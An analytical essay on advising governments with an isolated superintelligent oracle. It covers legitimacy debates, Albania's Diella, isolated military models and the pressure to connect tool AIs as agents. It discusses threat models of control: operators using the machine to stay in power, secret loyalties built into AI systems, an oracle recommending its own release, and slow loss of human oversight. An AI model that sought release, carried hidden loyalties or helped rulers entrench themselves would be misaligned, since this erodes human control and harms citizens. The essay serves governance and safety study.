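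If ministers behaved like these officers, their veto would be real, but *d* would be close to zero and the oracle would hardly improve their decisions. A government that had paid for a superintelligence would probably want to fix this, perhaps by requiring ministers to justify in writing every decision to overrule the oracle.

The experiments are weak evidence of how a cabinet would treat an oracle it had used for years, because the participants were using unfamiliar systems they did not yet trust. The persuasion experiments are less reassuring, but they didn't test ministers either. Ministers would probably resist the oracle at first, then defer to it more often after rejecting its advice had turned out badly a few times.

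### Being right and being in charge

If the oracle is better informed than ministers, perhaps they should follow its advice. Philosophers call rule by the better informed "epistocracy", and the argument for it has three steps.

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. The oracle knows which decisions are better.
3. People should therefore do what it recommends.

The second step holds at most for questions of fact, since a good forecasting record doesn't settle whose interests matter most. Still, many policy disputes are partly about facts.

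The philosopher David Estlund disputes the third step. In his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, he grants, for the sake of argument, that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. He writes, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should eat less without having any right to make the patient do so.

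Estlund thinks that political authority needs a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. People can reasonably worry that a group of experts shares a bias that nobody has identified. The same worry is at least as reasonable about an isolated superintelligence. Even if the machine is honest, a citizen who doubts it has no way to check.

Another philosopher, Joseph Raz, gave an account of authority that is more favourable to the machine. He argued that an authority is normally justified if people would act better by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. The oracle easily meets this standard when it forecasts tax receipts. But Raz made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. A country might reasonably apply this exception to its constitution, and perhaps to the balance between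 the interests of pensioners and children, but it would be odd to apply it to a revenue forecast.

A defender of the proposal can answer Estlund that the oracle has no authority, since it only gives advice, the cabinet decides, and voters can remove the cabinet. That is true in law, but if ministers always defer to the oracle on factual questions, replacing them changes less than voters expect. A minister who would be right 60 percent of the time unaided and a rival who would be right 70 percent of the time will reach the same factual conclusions if both defer to the oracle. Elections would still change a government's goals, but voters would gain little by choosing people with better judgement.

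Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that somebody who lives at the mercy of a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A sealed oracle isn't such a master as long as the government can switch it off and still govern. Governing without it becomes less realistic if the ministry has let its economists go because the oracle forecasts better than they do.

### Reasons that citizens can challenge

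In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts Estlund's discussion to computers. He uses "algocracy" to mean government that relies on algorithms to make public decisions. He worries that even a good decision can lose legitimacy if the people it affects can't understand it or take part in making it.

Suppose a government raises value-added tax and gives a rebate only to households with children under six. A mother of a seven-year-old asks why her family gets nothing. The minister answers that the oracle recommended the cut-off and is right 95 percent of the time. That gives her reason to think the cut-off is probably sensible, but no argument she can dispute. If the minister said that childcare costs fall sharply at school age, she could reply that hers hadn't.

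An oracle that writes prose can give arguments for its advice, which makes it less opaque than a program that only produces a score. But if a forecast depended on thousands of small effects, even an honest explanation might leave out most of what matters. Ministers could then repeat the explanation without being able to defend it against a good question.

Danaher considers two responses, which he calls resistance and accommodation. Resistance means keeping algorithms out of public decisions or limiting their role, which would give up some of their benefits. Accommodation means helping people keep up with the systems, such as by improving oversight or enhancing human abilities. He doubts that either would succeed without putting other valuable things at risk. For the sealed adviser, resistance would mean refusing its best advice, while accommodation would require officials who could follow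 a superintelligence's reasoning.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only by leading to violations of what the public is owed. On this view, the mother's complaint is serious if the government owed her an explanation or a fair hearing and she didn't get one. If it owed her neither, the complexity of the forecast is no objection. This is a useful correction to Danaher, because citizens already accept plenty of public decisions they can't follow, such as safety limits for bridges. But the cabinet still has a lot to explain, because a family that loses a benefit normally has a right to appeal, and the people who hear the appeal need reasons they can assess.

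### Choosing the goals and delegating the rest

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues for giving a larger role to AI that can formulate policy. He examines objections from political theory, including that people need to take part in politics, that machines aren't moral beings, and that government must be transparent and accountable. He concludes that none of them defeats the idea, as long as people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals. Under that condition, he thinks an AI technocracy could in theory improve participation and legitimacy as well as efficiency.

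This is like letting parliament choose the values while the oracle ranks the pension reforms. Ministers would have no reason to regret deferring to the oracle's forecasts, because elected politicians would already have chosen the goal.

Dividing the work this way is hard because people often discover what they want by working through details. A parliament might vote to leave no group worse off, then learn that this rules out closing even one half-empty rural hospital, and some members would reconsider the goal. If the oracle worked out all the details and officials carried them out, parliament might not notice the conflict until it had to pay to keep those hospitals open.

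Even when people agree on a goal, they still have to make value judgements, such as whether a longer drive to hospital makes rural families worse off. An honest oracle could list these judgements for parliament to make, but a thorough list might contain hundreds, and a busy parliament would be tempted to let the oracle make them.

### Losing influence gradually

A country could give up most of its decisions without voting to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society, including the economy and the state. Their scenario doesn't require a hostile machine, a sudden takeover or any single transformative advance.

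According to the argument, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI does more of this work, people lose some of their bargaining power, even if they keep the right to vote. Each replacement may look sensible on its own because the AI is cheaper or better, and an institution that refuses may fall behind its competitors.

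Consulting a sealed oracle takes relatively little control away from people. The machine replaces some judgement at the top of government, but people still collect the taxes, run the hospitals and serve in the army, and they could strike or refuse to carry out a disastrous plan that the cabinet adopted. Restricting the AI to a screen preserves this important protection, which would be lost if a sovereign AI ran the administration itself.

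The oracle could still weaken the people who are supposed to check it. A finance ministry that always uses the oracle's forecasts has little reason to train young economists to make their own. After ten years, the minister might be right only 55 percent of the time, and the oracle would be right in 94 percent of their disagreements instead of 93. Deferring to the oracle would then be even more reasonable, although relying on it had caused some of the minister's decline. The opposition would be worse off still if it had no oracle and could no longer hire independent experts.

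*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for combining a gradual loss of human power with uninterrupted technological progress. People who notice that they are losing influence could interrupt that progress by striking, passing laws or voting for parties that promise to slow AI down. Such a reaction is less likely if each step makes government work better and nobody can point to the moment when control was lost.

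*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for research, regulation and international coordination, along with ways to strengthen human influence. A government using a political oracle could start by publishing how often ministers overrule it and paying some economists to forecast without it. A rate near zero would be a warning that the ministers' approval had become a formality, though the rate would not show whether their decisions were right.

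### Voters and leaders who already ask

People already consult much weaker machines about politics. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI services such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, which is the role proposed for the superintelligence. He presumably had human advisers to ask as well, but outsiders couldn't tell how often the AI changed his mind.

Some people would let a machine do more than advise. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 percent of European respondents favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support was 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of British respondents opposed the idea. Answers to a hypothetical question may reflect dislike of politicians more than faith in algorithms, but politicians who overruled a popular oracle could not count on public support.

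American voters were turning to chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14 percent of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the nonprofit reports similar results on the web version.

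A superintelligence would presumably get polling hours right, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate it would be. They do show that a machine can be much more reliable on some questions than on others. The chatbots were answering questions both about facts such as registration deadlines and about which candidate would govern better. Voters can check a deadline on an official website, but they have no similar way to check a judgment about candidates.

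### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to giving an AI a seat in government. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a chatbot with an animated avatar, as a member of his cabinet. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions for government contracts. Rama promised that tenders would be free of corruption.

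The law treated Diella differently from a human minister. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for it, the Tirana Times reported, so there was still a person to blame. When Diella then addressed parliament from a large screen, opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new government's programme.

Diella began as a digital assistant helping citizens find services on a government website. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported in February 2026 that it was still technically a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu that there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. The actor whose face and voice the avatar uses was suing the government, saying she had agreed only to their use for the website assistant.

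A special court put senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest in December 2025 during an investigation into alleged corruption. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that the agency was still under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Even if Diella can't take a bribe, people choose its data, write its instructions and decide which contracts to give it.

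Diella still had the title of minister in November 2026, when Kalemi (2026) reported for the public broadcaster, in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, that "Minister Diella" had presented a new system of centralised procurement. The government's description of the system is more modest than the promise of 2025. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology supports every step of the process, but people still make the decisions.

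Defenders of the sealed oracle give the same assurance. It establishes who signs a contract, but an official might sign after carefully comparing the bids or after glancing at the recommended winner. To know which, Albanians would need to know how often officials reject the system's recommendations and whether those rejections turn out to be justified.

Albania also plans to give AI assistants to 83 members of parliament. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest strategic responses during debates, according to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. If all 83 members took their arguments from the same underlying system, their votes would no longer be independent judgements, so a large majority would be much weaker evidence of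 whether the machine was right.

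## Who controls the machine, and whether it would stay isolated

Albanian prosecutors are investigating the people behind the chatbot Diella. The people who control a political oracle are also its weak point, because even an honest and perfectly isolated machine serves whoever is allowed to question it. The fifth premise assumes that these people will keep the machine sealed and ask it only about politics and society.

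### The governing machine of 1948

On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, about a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. The article reviewed *Cybernetics*, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published weeks earlier (Triclot, 2010, *La machine à gouverner*). Dubarle had trained in mathematical logic and later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique de Paris, according to the French foresight centre Futuribles.

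Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints Dubarle's article. When he wrote it, computers covered more than 100 square metres and could already calculate a shell's path in less time than the shell took to land. Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect data on production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out how a situation would probably develop. He thought a larger one might cover all of a state's political decisions and make up for the obvious inadequacy of politicians' brains.

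He described politics as a game in the mathematical sense, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game and the only one coordinating them all. Everyone else would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, without the state needing to use violence.

Dubarle thought such a machine was still some way off, because people react to each result and so keep changing the rules. Gallup's polls had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election victory. Dubarle believed the forecasts could be stable only if most people were either too unaware to notice that skilled players were exploiting them or willing to leave decisions to a privileged few. A ruler who wanted better forecasts would therefore have a reason to keep the public ignorant or obedient, regardless of the machine's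 goals.

Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and replied that the machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to control everyone else. He added that leaders might also govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had devised them.

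The first part of that reply doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which would not be crude. Wiener warned in the same chapter that a machine that learns is in no way obliged to make decisions people would accept. But his warning about the owners applies to a machine of any ability, and a more capable machine gives its owners more power.

### Advice that helps its owner stay in office

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also noted in 2012 that the first group to have a superintelligent oracle would gain immense power. A monopoly on political advice is especially dangerous because a government could use the advice to stay in office, and so keep the oracle. A company whose oracle designed better batteries would become rich, but a government could still tax the company or break it up.

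Suppose a governing party normally has an even chance of winning each election, and exclusive use of the oracle raises this to 80 percent. Its chance of winning five elections in a row rises from 3 percent to 33 percent. The average number of elections it wins before losing one rises from one to four. With four-year terms, that means another sixteen years in office instead of another four.

The opposition would take over the machine when it finally won an election, so the advantage belongs to the office more than to the party. That is somewhat reassuring, but it also makes losing worse for the government, which would have another reason to postpone the election if it expected its opponents to use the machine against it.

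Restricting the machine to political and social questions would not stop the people who control it from using it to gain or keep power, because "How do we win the autumn election?" and "Which judges would resign if the president stayed on for a third term?" are both political questions.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine faster ways to seize power in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI could reduce that need if a leader replaced officials and soldiers with machines loyal only to that leader. A developer could also build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or a small group could get exclusive access to AI abilities such as strategic planning and persuasion.

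A sealed oracle can't replace a soldier, so plotters would still have to recruit people. But the oracle could help them judge whom to approach. Suppose a plot needs ten officers and fails if any of them refuses. If the plotters have an independent 80 percent chance of being right about each officer, the chance that all ten agree is 11 percent. If the oracle is right 98 percent of the time, that chance rises to 82 percent.

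A secret loyalty could be harder to find in a machine that a government keeps isolated, because fewer outsiders can test the machine. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for such loyalties, sharing access to the strongest ones, and requiring AI to refuse to help with coups.

The last of these works only if the operators want a machine that refuses. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the story, learned this through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. An army may want this for ordinary reasons, since a model that won't discuss weapons is of little use to it. But a machine that rarely refuses a general's lawful requests may also be less likely to refuse an unlawful one.

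### Rules for who may ask

A country could try to prevent abuse by controlling who questions the oracle and who sees the answers. Four possible rules have quite different costs:

| Rule | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every question a week in advance | At least a week | Everybody learns what the government is worried about |
| Require nine-tenths of parliament to approve each question | Days or months of bargaining | Every member learns the question |
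| Have a committee screen whatever leaves the room | Hours or days | The committee learns the substance of each answer |
| Let the government and its rivals read every answer together | Very little | The opposition learns whatever the cabinet learns |

Publishing questions in advance would deter the most shameless ones, since few ministers would want to announce the question about the judges. Outsiders could also point out loaded wording. But announcing some questions would do harm. If the cabinet announced that it would ask whether the largest bank was about to fail, depositors would start a run before it asked. Any government would want an exemption for emergencies, and a dishonest one would use it to avoid publishing its election questions. Somebody outside the government would also have to keep a log that the operators couldn't alter, or the operators could ask questions they hadn't published.

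The nine-tenths rule is stricter. In a parliament of 200 where the government holds 110 seats, a question would need 180 votes, including at least 70 of the opposition's 90. The opposition would be very unlikely to approve a question about how to beat it. However, any 21 members could block a question about the next pandemic, and a small party could demand a pension increase in return for its votes. An ordinary majority could also repeal the rule unless the constitution protected it. The vote covers only the question, so the answer to an approved question about pensions might still mention which reform would win the next election.

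A committee could divide control of the machine much as legislatures and courts divide important decisions. One official would question the machine but have no power to open the room or give orders. The official would then give a short statement to the committee, whose members would never see the screen. They would pass the statement on only if they all agreed that it dealt solely with the approved question. A machine trying to manipulate the committee would have to do so through the official's summary, without seeing how the members reacted.

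This protects people better from the machine than from its owners, because a prime minister who appoints the committee can fill it with allies. Short statements also leave out most of the reasoning citizens would need to challenge a decision.

The most direct way to break a monopoly on the machine's answers is to let political rivals read them too. If the leader of the opposition reads each answer at the same time as the prime minister, neither learns anything from it that the other doesn't, and each has a motive to point out anything in it that favours the other. The government still has an advantage because it controls the ministries that can act on the answer.

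Secrets also become harder to keep as the number of readers grows. If each reader independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking something each year, the yearly chance of a leak is 6 percent with three readers and 33 percent with twenty. So this rule suits decisions about pensions much better than decisions about war, which depend more on secrecy. Rival parties can also share an interest against everyone else. For example, the established parties might agree to ask how to keep a new party out of parliament.

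### Pressure to open the box

All of these rules slow a government down, but they don't bind its foreign rivals. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also thought that any rules built into a machine that were strict enough to be effective would make it less able than an unrestricted version, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

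Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* explains how this might happen. A tool AI only provides information for people to act on, while an agent AI acts by itself. Part of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes.

Suppose a government needs ten hours to respond to a banking panic. The oracle runs for one hour, and people spend the other nine collecting papers, reading the answer and arguing about it. An infinitely fast oracle would save only one hour. Giving it live data and the authority to guarantee deposits could save nearly all ten. As the oracle gets faster, the people around it account for a larger share of the delay.

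Gwern cites advanced chess, in which people play with help from computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, even slips of the mouse. Politics differs from chess because its rules don't settle what counts as winning, so people would still have something to contribute.

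The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. A political adviser that could commission its own surveys would probably forecast better than one that had to wait for its operators to provide polls.

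The size of this advantage is unclear, because today's models get much of their ability from learning to predict a fixed collection of text. If a sealed model were nearly as capable as a connected one, isolation would be less of a disadvantage than Gwern suggests. But the sealed model would also be easy to turn into an agent, because most of the hard work would already be done.

An honest oracle might even recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for achieving a goal uses the available resources well, and the AI is an unusually powerful resource. If ministers ask how to prevent bank failures, the most effective plan may be to let the AI monitor every bank directly, in which case they would have to reject good advice in order to keep it isolated.

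A crisis makes it much harder to keep the machine isolated. Suppose a country has one serious crisis a year, and each time there is a one in ten chance that ministers connect the machine and never disconnect it. The chance that it is still isolated after twenty years is only 12 percent. The first connection might well go smoothly, and anyone who wanted to disconnect the machine would then have to explain why the government should go back to working slowly.

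### Isolated models in government

Governments already use isolated AI, though to protect secrets. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had deployed a GPT-4-based model for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that the work took 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in theory use the system. The model could read files but not learn from them, so that it wouldn't absorb secrets and later reveal them.

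Microsoft isolated the model to keep secrets in, not to limit what it could do. The model could write code, which the political proposal would forbid. Secrecy gives a government a strong selfish reason to keep its network off the internet, which partly supports the fifth premise. But it gives no reason to separate the model from other computers on the same secret network, and those may matter most. Competition was already a factor too. The month before, Sheetal Patel, a CIA official, had told a conference that there was a race to apply generative AI to intelligence data and that she wanted her agency's side to win.

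Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were to develop AI workflows for national security missions. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude was for a time one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks, through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services.

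On 1 May 2026, the department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the list initially had seven companies and that Oracle joined that afternoon. The War Department said the systems would "augment warfighter decision-making in complex operational environments". Within two years, isolated models had gone from a novelty to a product the department could get from several competing suppliers.

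Anthropic was not among the eight. It had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department wanted the models available for "all lawful purposes". The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September 2026.

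The dispute was about what people may do with a model, not whether a model may act, so it doesn't directly test isolation. But it does illustrate Vinge's argument, because when one supplier insisted on limits, the customer turned to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case, because the leading model changes so often. This is sensible for a buyer, but it leaves any one supplier with little power to insist on limits.

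The people who use these systems also push against the restrictions. One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the military's unclassified AI platform, or to use it inside an email inbox. People in that position are unlikely to defend the restrictions for long. In July, the platform's task force was already training sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

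Outside government, leading models now routinely work as connected agents. These examples all involve systems well short of superintelligence, and officials might be more careful with a machine they feared. But they would also have more to gain from connecting it.

### Why nuclear restraint has lasted

States sometimes refrain from using or acquiring weapons that could give them a military advantage. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though nuclear powers have lost wars against countries that had none. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do.

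Historians disagree about how much of this restraint was moral, but several practical conditions helped. A government that attacked another nuclear power could expect retaliation. Countries under an ally's protection had less need for their own weapons. Making the material for a bomb takes large plants that are hard to hide, and the whole world would notice a nuclear explosion over a city. There is also a clear line between using a nuclear weapon and not using one.

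Few of these conditions apply to a sealed oracle. A government that connects its machine to live market data isn't attacking anybody, so its rivals have no obvious response, and they may not even find out. The government can also reduce the machine's isolation in small steps. It might first let a computer read the output screen, then add the data feed, and later let the machine draft orders for officials to sign. Each step would bring an immediate benefit, whereas a government gains nothing from using a nuclear weapon in ordinary times.

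Fear could still keep governments from connecting a superintelligence if leaders believed that doing so would endanger their own country as much as its rivals. Governments would then have a common interest in isolation, but they would need a way to check on one another. The proposal's crude hardware would help, because a foreign inspector can look for a cable leaving a room without knowing anything about the model inside. A rule that forbids every electronic connection is also easier to enforce than one that permits "appropriate" connections.

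Each government would have to admit foreigners to one of its most secret rooms for as long as the machine ran. It would also have to convince them that it had no second machine elsewhere. Governments would accept such an agreement more readily before they had such machines than after their ministries depended on connected ones.
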